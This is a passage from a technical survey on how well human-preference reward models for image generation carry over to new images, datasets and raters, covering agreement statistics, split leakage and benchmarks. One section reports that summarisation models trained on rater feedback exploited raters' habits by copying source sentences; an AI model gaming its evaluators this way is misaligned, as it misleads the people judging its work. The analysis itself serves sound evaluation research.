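Accuracies on different test sets are hard to compare because raters agree more on some sets than on others. The reward model in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) scored 66.8% on ImageReward's test set and 85.4% on HPD v2's. HPD v2's raters agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, against 65.3% for ImageReward's, so at least part of the gap in accuracy probably comes from this difference in agreement. The model may well also handle the HPD v2 images better.

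Ma and colleagues' dataset, HPDv3, shows how much agreement can depend on selection. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and all of them had passed an exam. Twenty professional artists had labelled 600 pairs, and a candidate had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 out of 20 pairs. Someone who guessed would almost never pass, and someone who agreed with the artists on 70% of pairs would pass only about a quarter of the time, so the exam screens out different tastes as well as carelessness. The researchers then trained HPSv3 on choices that Midjourney users had made among their own images, and on the annotated pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. That threshold gives clean labels, but it removes many of the pairs on which people really differ.

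Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement on the HPD v2 test set, so convergence must be a different measure or come from different pairs. We therefore can't conclude from the 76.5% and 78.1% figures that HPDv3's raters agreed less.

The rule for combining votes also matters. In *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 people compared images made from long prompts and could call a tie. Under the first rule, an image wins if at least eight people express a preference and at least 75% of them choose it. An image can therefore win with six votes even if seven people call a tie.

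### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so 65% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. When one answer is very common, chance agreement is higher still: if two raters each call 95% of captions good at random, they agree about 90% of the time. Reliability coefficients correct for this. The most general of them is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

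Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It can handle missing votes and numerical scores, where a small difference counts as less disagreement than a large one. Fleiss' kappa, a common alternative, is almost identical to alpha when every item has the same number of raters and there are enough ratings, as *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes.

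When the two answers are equally common, raters would agree half the time by chance, so alpha equals 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement rate. The same quantity appears under the square root in the formula for the limit. ImageReward's agreement rate of 65.3% gives an alpha of about 0.31, and HPD v2's 78.1% gives 0.56.

Coefficients from recent image studies vary just as widely:

- Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, had three people compare sets of eight images on a five-point scale. Kappa was 0.57 for short photo captions used as prompts and 0.58 for long descriptions, but 0.33 for prompts from real users. The three generators were the same throughout. The researchers suggest that real users more often ask for a particular style or mood.
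- In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 image pairs. When two of them both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time, which would be an alpha of about 0.68 if the two answers were equally common. With ties as a third answer, kappa for the whole study was 0.49.
- In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three people compared 160 pairs of images made from language models' written ideas. They were unanimous on 73.8% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.69.

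These figures come from small panels and particular comparisons, so they don't show that people now agree more about images than they did in 2023. How a study treats ties can alone move its figure from one end of this range to the middle.

An agreement coefficient also means little unless several people judged the same item. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), only one person rated each pair, so the researchers calculated alpha over all the ratings of each generator instead. This measures how consistent a generator's ratings were across different images, not whether two people would agree about the same pair.

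Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that requiring an agreement coefficient of at least 0.6 for good data, as many fields do, is unreasonable for subjective tasks with varied raters. They note that preference tests typically reach only 0.3 to 0.5. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against reading low agreement as proof of bad data, and recommends reporting how the votes are spread alongside the coefficient.

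### Agreement between two panels

High agreement within a panel may only mean that its members are alike. To find out whether a reward could carry over to other people, we need to know whether two panels agree with each other. Wong and colleagues developed a measure for this, which they call cross-kappa:

κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement between panels)/(disagreement expected by chance)

To measure observed disagreement, the calculation pairs each rating in one panel with each rating of the same item in the other. It excludes pairs from within a panel. To measure chance disagreement, it pairs ratings regardless of item.

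Cross-kappa is low if the panels have different views or if the raters within each panel disagree a lot. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by √(reliability of panel X × reliability of panel Y). The result is close to 1 if raters from different panels disagree no more than raters within the same panel do.

The test used four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos on the same platform with the same form. For sadness, reliability was 0.51 in Mexico City and 0.52 in Budapest, and cross-kappa between them was 0.47. The normalised value was 0.91, so raters in the two cities saw sadness in much the same faces. For awe, reliability was only about 0.12 in each city and cross-kappa was 0.08, but the normalised value was still 0.69. Most of the low agreement on awe between the cities therefore came from inconsistency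 among raters within each city.

For contentment, by contrast, reliability was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but cross-kappa was −0.03, no better than chance. A reward model could predict Mexico City's contentment ratings as well as possible and still be useless in Kuala Lumpur. Neither an ordinary test set from Mexico City nor a high alpha would reveal the problem.

We can do the same for ImageReward, since Xu and colleagues report agreement within and between two groups, researchers and hired raters. If chance agreement is 50%, reliability is 0.42 for the researchers and 0.31 for the hired raters, and cross-kappa is 0.31. The normalised value is 0.31/√(0.42 × 0.31), or about 0.85. The two groups seem to have had broadly similar preferences, although the large spreads in the agreement figures make this a rough estimate. The hired raters had also trained on the researchers'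 guidelines, so 0.85 may overstate how well the preferences would carry over to people who had never read those guidelines.

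## Does a reward carry over to new images?

To test a reward model, researchers can hold out some of the comparisons, or whole images, prompts, generators or datasets. Each step removes something the model could have relied on. Reward models predict votes on new prompts about as well as people predict one another's votes, and they also work on images from most new generators. Their accuracy drops by roughly five percentage points on a new dataset, but a new dataset nearly always has new raters and a new question as well as new images.

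### Known images and known prompts

The weakest test holds out comparisons but not images. For example, nine ranked images give 36 pairs, of which 30 could be used for training and six for testing. If the training votes put A above B and B above C, any model that fits these votes and gives each image a single score will also put A above C. A model can therefore pass using only what it learned about these nine images, so passing is no evidence about how well it scores images without votes.

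Holding out some images while training on others from the same prompts is a real test, because the reward model can't have memorized votes on the test images. It may still have learned something that applies only to one prompt, such as that people who asked for a company logo wanted a plain background. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. A generator given the same prompt twice may produce two pictures with the same pose, lighting and colours, and a reward model that has memorized the score of one can reuse it for the other. Removing identical files doesn't catch this, so researchers have to compare what the images show and keep similar ones on the same side of the split.

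### New prompts

A prompt-disjoint split rules out learning that applies only to a single prompt, provided the prompts are different enough. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the entries in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by users of a web application, have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. These prompts make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. If someone put a random tenth of the entries in a test set, nearly all of the frequent prompts would also be in the training set, so about a third of the test entries would have prompts seen in training.

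Reworded prompts are harder to detect. People who use image generators often repeat an idea with different style words. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT strip style words and artists' names from users' prompts to make them easier for raters to understand. Removing these words can also make prompts that differed only in style almost identical. The researchers chose separate prompts for testing but describe no check for near-matches.

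Photographs create a similar leak. HPD v2 includes photographs from COCO Captions, a collection with about five captions per photograph. If one caption goes into the training set and another into the test set, the same photograph appears in both sets under different prompts. An image-disjoint split prevents this by keeping each photograph in only one set.

*HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a successor to the reward model HPSv3 and describes a stricter filter. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar vectors. They went through the prompts one by one and dropped any whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more to that of a prompt they had already kept (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

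Even so, their dataset, HPDv3++, could have a different leak. Raters chose the best and worst of six images for each prompt, once for fit to the prompt and once for aesthetics. Each prompt supplies at most one pair for each quality. The dataset has about 212,800 pairs from about 185,400 prompts, so at least 27,000 prompts must supply a pair for both. One of these prompts could therefore be in the training set for aesthetics and in the test set for prompt fit, with some of the same images. The researchers don't say whether they prevented this.

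### New generators

Testing a reward model on images from new generators shows whether it has learned only the quirks of the generators in its training data. HPD v2 was an early test of this. Its training set has real photographs and images from four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2). Its test set adds five more generators. For each of 400 test prompts, ten people ranked nine generated images, plus a photograph for the 100 prompts that came from COCO. In the training set, only one person ranked each group of four images.

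The same team of raters judged both sets of images under the same guidelines. Because the test changed the images but not the raters or the question they answered, it is more informative about new images than most later comparisons.

HPS v2, the reward model that Wu and colleagues fitted to the training set, reached 83.3% accuracy on the full test set. They also list its accuracy for each of the 45 combinations of image sources. The table shows averages of these accuracies and of the agreement between raters on the same combinations.

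| Sources of the two images | HPS v2's accuracy | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both in training | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| One in training, one new | 90.3% | 85.1% |
| Both new | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Both new, without VQGAN+CLIP | 81.5% | 74.2% |

The two columns use different standards. The accuracies appear to count each image pair once, against the ten raters' combined ranking, whereas agreement compares single raters. It is therefore safer to compare numbers within a column than between columns.

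People found pairs from two new generators easier to judge than pairs from two familiar sources, since they agreed more often (71.6% against 66.3%), but HPS v2 was slightly less accurate on the new pairs. Almost all of this mismatch comes from one generator, VQGAN+CLIP. Without it, HPS v2 was more accurate on pairs from new generators than on familiar ones, as the raters' agreement would suggest. On pairs of VQGAN+CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, two raters agreed 81.9% of the time, but HPS v2 picked the right image only 70.5% of the time. When VQGAN+CLIP was paired with FuseDream and with VQ-Diffusion, HPS v2's accuracy was 51.5%, close to guessing.

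The way VQGAN+CLIP works may explain this. It adjusts an image step by step until CLIP, the model behind CLIP score, rates it as a close match to the prompt. HPS v2 is CLIP with further training on human choices, so it may have kept the errors in CLIP that give these images high scores. This explanation is only a guess, because FuseDream also searches for images that CLIP rates highly, and HPS v2 was right on 87.3% of the pairs that compared FuseDream with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

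Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on the test set, which is another form of leakage. This probably made little difference, since most of the other settings they report came within about one point of the final score. The five new generators were mostly weaker than the ones in training, which is a more serious limitation. The test shows that a reward model can recognise bad images from an unfamiliar source, but developers usually need it to judge images from a generator that is better than any in its training data.

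### New datasets

The strongest ordinary test is to try the reward on another dataset. This rules out anything specific to one collection of images, one panel of raters or one set of instructions. Ma and colleagues compared eight models on four test sets. The table gives the models' pairwise accuracies in per cent.

| Model | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.1 | 48.6 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
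| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 76.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPS | 77.6 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS is the predecessor of HPS v2. MPS is a later reward model trained on its own dataset. The Aesthetic Score Predictor rates how good an image looks without using the prompt.

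Reward models do better on the datasets they were trained on. PickScore beats HPS v2 by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's own dataset, and HPS v2 beats PickScore by 3.5 points on HPD v2, its own. Averaging the two leads cancels out any general difference in quality and leaves each model an advantage of about 5.1 points on its own dataset. The same calculation gives 4.4 points for ImageReward and HPS v2, and 6.5 for ImageReward and PickScore. These 2023 reward models therefore lost about 4 to 6.5 points on another model's dataset, which is modest but large compared with the few points that often separate rival models.

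A reward can also carry over completely. HPS v2 scored 65.7% on ImageReward's test set, slightly above ImageReward's own 65.1%, even though a different team had judged those images. However, both datasets took prompts from DiffusionDB, so HPD v2's training set may include cleaned-up versions of some of ImageReward's test prompts.

A reward model's advantage on its own test set comes partly from the instructions given to raters, rather than from the images. The Aesthetic Score Predictor, which ignores the prompt, beats ImageReward by 2.8 points on HPD v2 but trails it by 7.7 points on ImageReward's test set. Raters for HPD v2 had instructions to prefer a clearly more attractive image over a badly distorted or blurry one that fits the prompt better. A reward model that gives more weight to the prompt will lose points under this rule, even if it represents the new images perfectly.

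Every model in the table scores lower on HPDv3 than on HPD v2. HPS v2, for example, scores 83.3% on HPD v2 and 65.3% on HPDv3. Ma and colleagues built HPDv3 by extending HPD v2 with images from ten more generators, including recent ones such as FLUX.1-dev, and with 57,759 high-quality photographs. The newer images may not be the only cause of the lower scores, because the raters were also new, had all passed an exam, and chose between two images instead of ranking a group.

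An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that new images and new raters are not the main reason HPS v2 does poorly on HPDv3. They trained the CLIP model that underlies HPS v2 on their new data. If HPS v2 had failed because its training data lacked such images and raters, this model should have done much better. It scored 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly worse than HPS v2. The settings may not have suited CLIP, but the result suggests that CLIP itself is the obstacle, perhaps because it doesn't pick up the differences that determine raters' choices in these pairs.

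HPSv3 reached 76.9% accuracy with the same training data and a much larger base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which takes both images and text. With a smaller version of Qwen2-VL, accuracy was 66.3%. HPSv3 also predicts how uncertain each score is, so that doubtful votes have less influence on training. Removing this feature lowers accuracy only to 76.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the base model.

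Ma and colleagues call HPSv3 stable because its score drops only 8.5 points from HPD v2 to HPDv3. But its training data came from the same collections as both test sets, so the comparison does not measure transfer. A better test would be to train Qwen2-VL on HPD v2 alone and test it on HPDv3. HPSv3's scores on ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic may be better evidence. However, Ma and colleagues report 1.5 million training pairs, and HPDv3 has only 1.17 million comparisons, so some pairs may have come from other datasets, possibly including these two.

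They report that HPSv3 improves on PickScore by 17.2% and on HPS v2 by 19.3%. In percentage points, the table gives gains of 11.3 and 11.6. The 17.2% is correct as a relative gain (11.3 is 17.2% of 65.6), but the relative gain over HPS v2 is 17.8%, so the 19.3% seems to be an error.

### Images better than the ones in training

Suppose a reward model was trained on pairs in which one image had a distorted face or lacked the object in the prompt. It could predict most votes by detecting these faults alone. A newer generator may produce several images without these faults. Their scores will then be close together, and small errors can reverse their order. People still prefer some of these images to others, perhaps for a more natural texture or pose, but predicting the training votes rarely required learning these preferences.

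*HPSv3++* gives some evidence on whether a reward carries over to new images. The researchers measured the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within groups of images made for the same prompt. It was 3.53 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which were in HPSv3's training data, and 2.79 for images from Qwen-Image, a newer and much better generator that was not. Training on votes about Qwen-Image doubled the standard deviation for that generator to 5.63, but raised it only to 3.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

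A wide spread doesn't mean the order is correct, though, because doubling every gap would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged. The narrow spread could also be partly because Qwen-Image's outputs really are more alike in quality.

Old reward models remain more useful for ranking whole generators than for scoring single images. Across 11 generators, Ma and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between HPS v2's ranking and people's, compared with 0.94 for HPSv3. Averaging over thousands of images removes much of the error in single scores, and the 11 included some very weak generators that are easy to rank. Among the better ones, HPS v2 gave Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev identical scores.

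Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, claim that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP, a similar model of images and text, score richly detailed images too low. They had a language model add detail to users' prompts, then used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to make images from the original and the expanded prompts. The average scores changed as follows:

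| Measure | Images from original prompts | Images from expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

Their explanation is that CLIP measures how closely the image and the text match in both directions. They approximate its score as

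I(v;t)/√(I(t) × I(v))

Here I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v) the amount in the image and I(v;t) the amount they share. Suppose a short prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image that also contains 4 units, and shares 3 of them with the prompt, scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A detailed image that contains 9 units, and shares the same 3, scores 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. The detailed image shows everything the plain one does, but its extra detail lowers its score. The formula is an informal model of CLIP, not a derivation of how it works.

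The effect is clear for CLIP and BLIP, smaller for ImageReward, which was trained on human votes, and almost absent for HPS v2 and PickScore. PickScore's average fell by 0.02, whereas training a generator to score higher on PickScore raised it by about 0.7. So training on human choices seems to remove most of the problem.

Whether the scores are too low also depends on whether people prefer the detailed images. To train and test their own reward models, Ba and colleagues made 360,000 images from expanded prompts and ranked each one above both images of an existing Pick-a-Pic pair, without collecting votes on the new images. PickScore already agrees with this ranking in 75.4% of comparisons between a new image and the better of the two old ones. The remaining 24.6% are all errors only if people would always choose the new image, and presumably they sometimes wouldn't, because they may not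 want the extra detail.

The order that the researchers assigned also accounts for all of the headline gain. Ba and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10% over existing reward models. Their best model averages 88.8% and PickScore 79.0%, a gain of 9.8 percentage points, or 12.4% in relative terms. On the comparisons with the new images, their model scores 100%, as one would expect of a model that learned to put such images first. On the pairs that people voted on, it scores 66.4%, below PickScore's 74.8%.

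### Adjusting the reward to the generator

An ordinary reward model scores every image by the same function, whether it comes from a weak generator or a strong one. HPSv3++ instead takes the generator's capability into account. A small network looks at the images for a prompt and estimates how capable their generator is. This estimate then adjusts the last part of the reward model, which turns features of the image into a score. The idea is that gross faults can decide the score when the generator is weak, and finer differences can decide it when the generator is strong. (A second input says how long the generator has trained against the reward.)

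The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first trained it on the human votes about Qwen-Image's outputs, removing the part of any update that would have undone what the model had learned from HPDv3. They then added the capability estimate and trained on a mixture of votes and unrated images from four generators, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. For the unrated images, the training objective favored a wider spread of scores within each group and a consistent order between generators.

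| Test set | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 76.9 | 86.7 | +9.8 |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.8 | 76.3 | +5.5 |
| MJ-Bench, fit to the prompt | 69.0 | 69.8 | +0.8 |
| MJ-Bench, image quality | 97.6 | 98.7 | +1.1 |
| HPDv3++, aesthetics | 74.8 | 79.1 | +4.3 |
| HPDv3++, fit to the prompt | 73.3 | 88.1 | +14.8 |
| ImageReward | 66.8 | 66.0 | −0.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.2 | 70.5 | −1.7 |

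The abstract gives the first two gains as "9.8%" and "5.5%", but these are percentage points, and the relative gains would be 12.7% and 7.8%. GenAI-Bench and MJ-Bench are test sets from other research groups, so results on them are the better evidence of transfer. Gains on these two range from under one point to 5.5 points. Accuracy fell slightly on the two older test sets.

The large gains on HPDv3++ are weaker evidence. Its test images come from Qwen-Image, which also supplied the training images, so only the prompts are new. Each pair contains the best and worst of six images, which makes it easier to judge than a random pair. The researchers also discarded any pair on which HPSv3 and another AI judge both disagreed with the human choice. This removes some labelling mistakes, but also pairs that are hard for AI judges to get right.

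The filter seems to favour HPSv3. When the researchers trained a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on HPSv3's data, it scored 77.6% on HPDv3, slightly better than HPSv3. But on HPDv3++ it scored about 67% for both qualities, six to eight points below HPSv3. A likely reason is that HPSv3 had helped choose the test pairs.

This newer model gives a rough idea of how much votes on a new generator help. After the first stage of training, its accuracy on HPDv3++ rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetics and from 67.4% to 79.8% for prompt fit, while its accuracy on HPDv3 fell by about one point. But the votes also came from new raters answering two separate questions, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to familiarity with Qwen-Image.

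Accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 76.5% to 86.7% in the second stage, without any votes from new raters. This may be partly because most pairs in HPDv3 compare images from different generators. A reward model that has learned to rank strong generators above weak ones can predict many of these votes by recognising which generator made each image. That would not help a developer choose between two images from the same generator. Recognising generators can't explain the whole gain, though, because accuracy also rose in the second stage on HPDv3++, where both images always come from Qwen-Image.

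### Current generators

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) tests AI judges on outputs from 23 models and agents. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing text and images together, and reasoning with images. The general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts on 66 to 75% of pairs, and the older GPT-4o on 59%. Gemini 3 Pro was the best AI judge, at 75 to 80%, while people scored above 90%.

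The human score is high partly because the benchmark includes only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed. For the same reason, disagreement among raters can't explain why the best judge is more than ten points behind.

Some of the gap probably comes from how well a model understands what an image shows, which matters more once most images look good. Su and colleagues found that training a model on people's choices can weaken this ability. On a test that asks which of two similar descriptions fits an image, HPSv3 scored 66.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model without preference training, scored 83.4%. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the difference may come from the base models. However, Su and colleagues saw the same kind of decline when they trained a smaller model on ImageReward's votes.

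To fix this, they added about 37,000 training pairs in which the image stays the same and only one of two prompts is correct. The resulting model understood images much better than reward models fitted to votes alone. Yet it scored 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, about the same as HPSv3's 66.8%, so an ordinary test on new images would not have shown the difference between the two models.

Accuracy also depends on the type of prompt. For image generation, the judges in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* did worst on prompts from WISE, which require knowledge of the world, with accuracies between 47% and 66%. One such prompt might ask for the food that people traditionally eat at a certain festival, without naming the dish. Both images may be attractive and free of technical flaws, so a judge can't reliably pick the right one unless it can identify the dish.

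## Does a reward carry over to raters held out from the same pool?

A reward model that predicts votes on new images may have learned what makes an image good, or it may have learned the habits of the people who voted. For example, if raters in a hurry tend to pick the brighter of two images, the reward model can learn to score bright images higher. An ordinary test set won't reveal this because the same people supplied its votes.

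In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models at OpenAI on the choices of raters from Scale AI, a data annotation company, and then had raters from the same company judge the results. They call this kind of evaluation "perilous". Success shows that the system fits these raters' judgments, but not that the judgments capture what the researchers care about. Training also gives the system an incentive to exploit quirks in how the raters work.

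Their own summarisation models may have done this. The raters were told to penalise inaccurate summaries but were told nothing about copying, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for it as a quick way to judge accuracy. The raters preferred the copied summaries to summaries written by people. When choosing the best of four summaries of online posts, the researchers agreed with the raters only 46% of the time, but with one another about 60% of the time (guessing gives 25%). Careless choices may explain part of this gap, but the raters also seem to have had a standard of their own.

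### How to split the raters

A rater-disjoint split tests whether a reward depends on the particular people who supplied the training data. It takes five steps:

1. Store an anonymous identifier with every judgment, and keep it the same for each rater throughout.
2. Divide the raters at random into groups, for example five.
3. Fit the reward model to the judgments of four groups.
4. Test it on the fifth group. For comparison, also test it on judgments from the four training groups that were not used to fit it.
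5. Repeat until every group has been the held-out group once, and average the results.

Both tests in step 4 should use prompts and images that are absent from training. Otherwise the reward model could do well with new raters because it has memorised other people's votes on the same images. Holding out a fifth of the prompts as well as a fifth of the raters leaves only 64% of the judgments for training, if everyone judges every prompt. The test on new raters uses 4%, the test on known raters uses 16%, and the remaining 16% (the held-out raters' votes on training prompts) go unused.

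The difference between the two accuracies in step 4 is the effect of changing raters. If accuracy on the same images is 70% with known raters and 65% with new ones, changing the raters lowered it by five points. The groups also need enough people, because in a group of eight, one eccentric rater can shift the result noticeably, no matter how many votes each person casts.

It also matters that raters are grouped at random. Choosing test raters because they agree with the researchers, as Xu and colleagues did for ImageReward, makes the test group less varied than the pool. Even a perfect rater-disjoint split can't detect a habit that the whole pool shares, because if everyone at the annotation company rewards copying, the held-out raters will too.

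### InstructGPT's held-out labelers

The best-known test of this kind used text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained against a learned reward. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, through Upwork and Scale AI to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. For the test, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time, with three random seeds.

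These reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points with new raters, so the models kept seven eighths of their advantage over guessing.

The 72.4% presumably comes from comparisons that were not used in training. If it includes training comparisons, memorisation would account for some of the 2.8-point gap, and the change of raters would have lowered accuracy by less than 2.8 points. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new labeler's choices only about three points less accurately than another labeler would have.

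Ouyang and colleagues also tested the trained generator with a separate group of labelers from the same vendors, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. This is encouraging, but the training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and two groups with fairly different tastes can both favour a system that is so much better.

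The drop in the five-group test may also be small partly because the labelers worked closely together. They had passed the same screening test, onboarding and detailed instructions were the same for everyone, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. The 2.8 points therefore measure individual habits within a team that had learned to judge alike. Ouyang and colleagues call their study of held-out labelers preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more work.

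### When the input reveals the rater

A model can sometimes learn the habits of individual people as well as the average habits of a panel, because the input reveals which person is involved. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found this in language-understanding datasets whose examples were written by crowdworkers. Written examples reveal more about a person than votes do, so the paper's figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for image rewards, but its method of testing for the effect is useful.

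Giving the language model BERT each writer's identifier along with the text raised its accuracy on all three datasets, for example from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When BERT was then trained to guess the writer from the text alone, it was good at recognising the most productive writers in two of the datasets, including one person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

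Next, they compared a random split with splits in which the test examples came from five writers who were absent from training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on all five such splits than on the random split. The change ranged from −9.5 to +6.5 points on CommonsenseQA, where repeated runs varied widely, and from −4.6 to +2.5 points on MNLI.

To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the examples had just been hard, training on a few more from the same person should not have helped so much. Accuracy changed little on MNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples. Having many writers,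 none of whom dominates, seems to protect against the problem. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples.

Raters who only choose between images leave no such traces if researchers assign the images at random. But if raters judge images for prompts they wrote themselves, the wording can reveal who is judging.

### Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

Raters write their own prompts in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), one of the main datasets for image rewards. The researchers built a web application where a user types a prompt, sees two images and either picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. The researchers found users through social media, required them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and banned people who voted implausibly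 fast. Unlike hired raters, these users had come to make images and knew what they wanted.

Kirstain and colleagues fitted a reward model called PickScore to these votes. PickScore is a version of CLIP that turns the prompt and the image into vectors and scores the image by how well the two match. Training fits the scores to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula and treats a tie as an even split. Votes on frequent prompts get less weight, so that a few prompts don't dominate. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts.

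The researchers drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, kept one vote for each, and split these votes evenly between a validation set and a test set. They trained on every vote whose prompt was in neither set. This keeps the test prompts out of training but not the test users, and the paper mentions no other rule that excludes them. The average training user contributed about 133 votes on eight or nine prompts, so many test users probably supplied training votes on their other prompts. PickScore might have learned to associate a style of prompt with its author's taste, although with thousands of users this effect is probably small.

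PickScore's accuracy on the test set was 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for chance. Chance is above 50% because a prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer and half a point if exactly one of the two is a tie. If 13.6% of the users' answers were ties, always predicting a tie would score 0.136 + 0.864/2, or 56.8%.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy superhuman, by which they mean better than a person who doesn't know what the user had in mind. The experts they compared it with were friends and colleagues of theirs who lacked that knowledge. A user who typed "a panda bear as a mad scientist", for example, may have pictured a cartoon or a realistic photograph, and an expert could only guess which. PickScore had no access to the user's idea either, but it had learned from more than half a million votes by such users. A model can also beat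 individual people just by predicting the most popular choice. To find out how well anyone could predict these users, the researchers could have asked some of them to judge the same pair twice.

The lead over the experts is also small. On 500 votes, 2.5 points is 12 or 13 votes, and each score has a standard error of about two points from the choice of test examples. (The ± 0.142 reported with PickScore's accuracy describes variation between three training runs.) The researchers also tuned when each model should predict a tie, while the experts had to decide for themselves. The test shows that PickScore predicts a user's choice about as well as an outsider can, but not clearly better.

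The same friends and colleagues also gave their own preferences, which is better evidence that the reward carries over to new raters. For each of 100 test prompts, the researchers generated 100 images and selected the best one according to each of several measures, including PickScore and CLIP. These raters preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons, and to a single image generated in the ordinary way in 71.4%. In another test, the raters ranked images that nine versions of image generators had made from photo captions. The versions' win rates based on PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with their win rates based on the raters' rankings.

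So training on web users' votes helped PickScore predict the taste of people who had presumably cast few or none of those votes. These results don't show how much less accurate it was for them than for web users, because no web users judged the same images.

### Image rewards and new raters

Tests of image reward models on held-out raters are still rare. In an early one, Rodríguez-Pardo and Bilen (2019, *Personalised aesthetics with residual adapters*) trained a neural network on the ratings of 173 people in FLICKR-AES, a collection of about 40,000 photographs, and tested it on 37 other people and new photographs. On average, the network's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.531 with a new rater's ratings. For individual raters the correlation ranged from 0.186 to 0.692, which is more variation than chance should produce with at least 105 photographs per person. So one reward can suit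 most new raters moderately well and still be nearly useless for some of them. The paper reports no figure for the training raters on new photographs, so we don't know how much less accurate the network was for new raters.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test, and it makes this comparison. Its dataset, PAM∃LA, contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 15 people rated each image on a sliding scale. The test set has 914 images that are absent from training, with ratings from 82 people who had supplied training data and 27 who had not. The researchers left out about 5,000 ratings to keep every new rater in a single set.

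They fitted a reward model to these ratings and two older collections, one of artworks and one of photographs. The full version learns a separate set of numbers for each training rater to represent that person's taste. For a new rater, it uses the person's ratings of 15 images to find the five training raters with the most similar taste, then blends their numbers. Another version leaves out individual identity but still uses details such as age and gender. The table gives pairwise accuracy on new images, averaged over the three collections.

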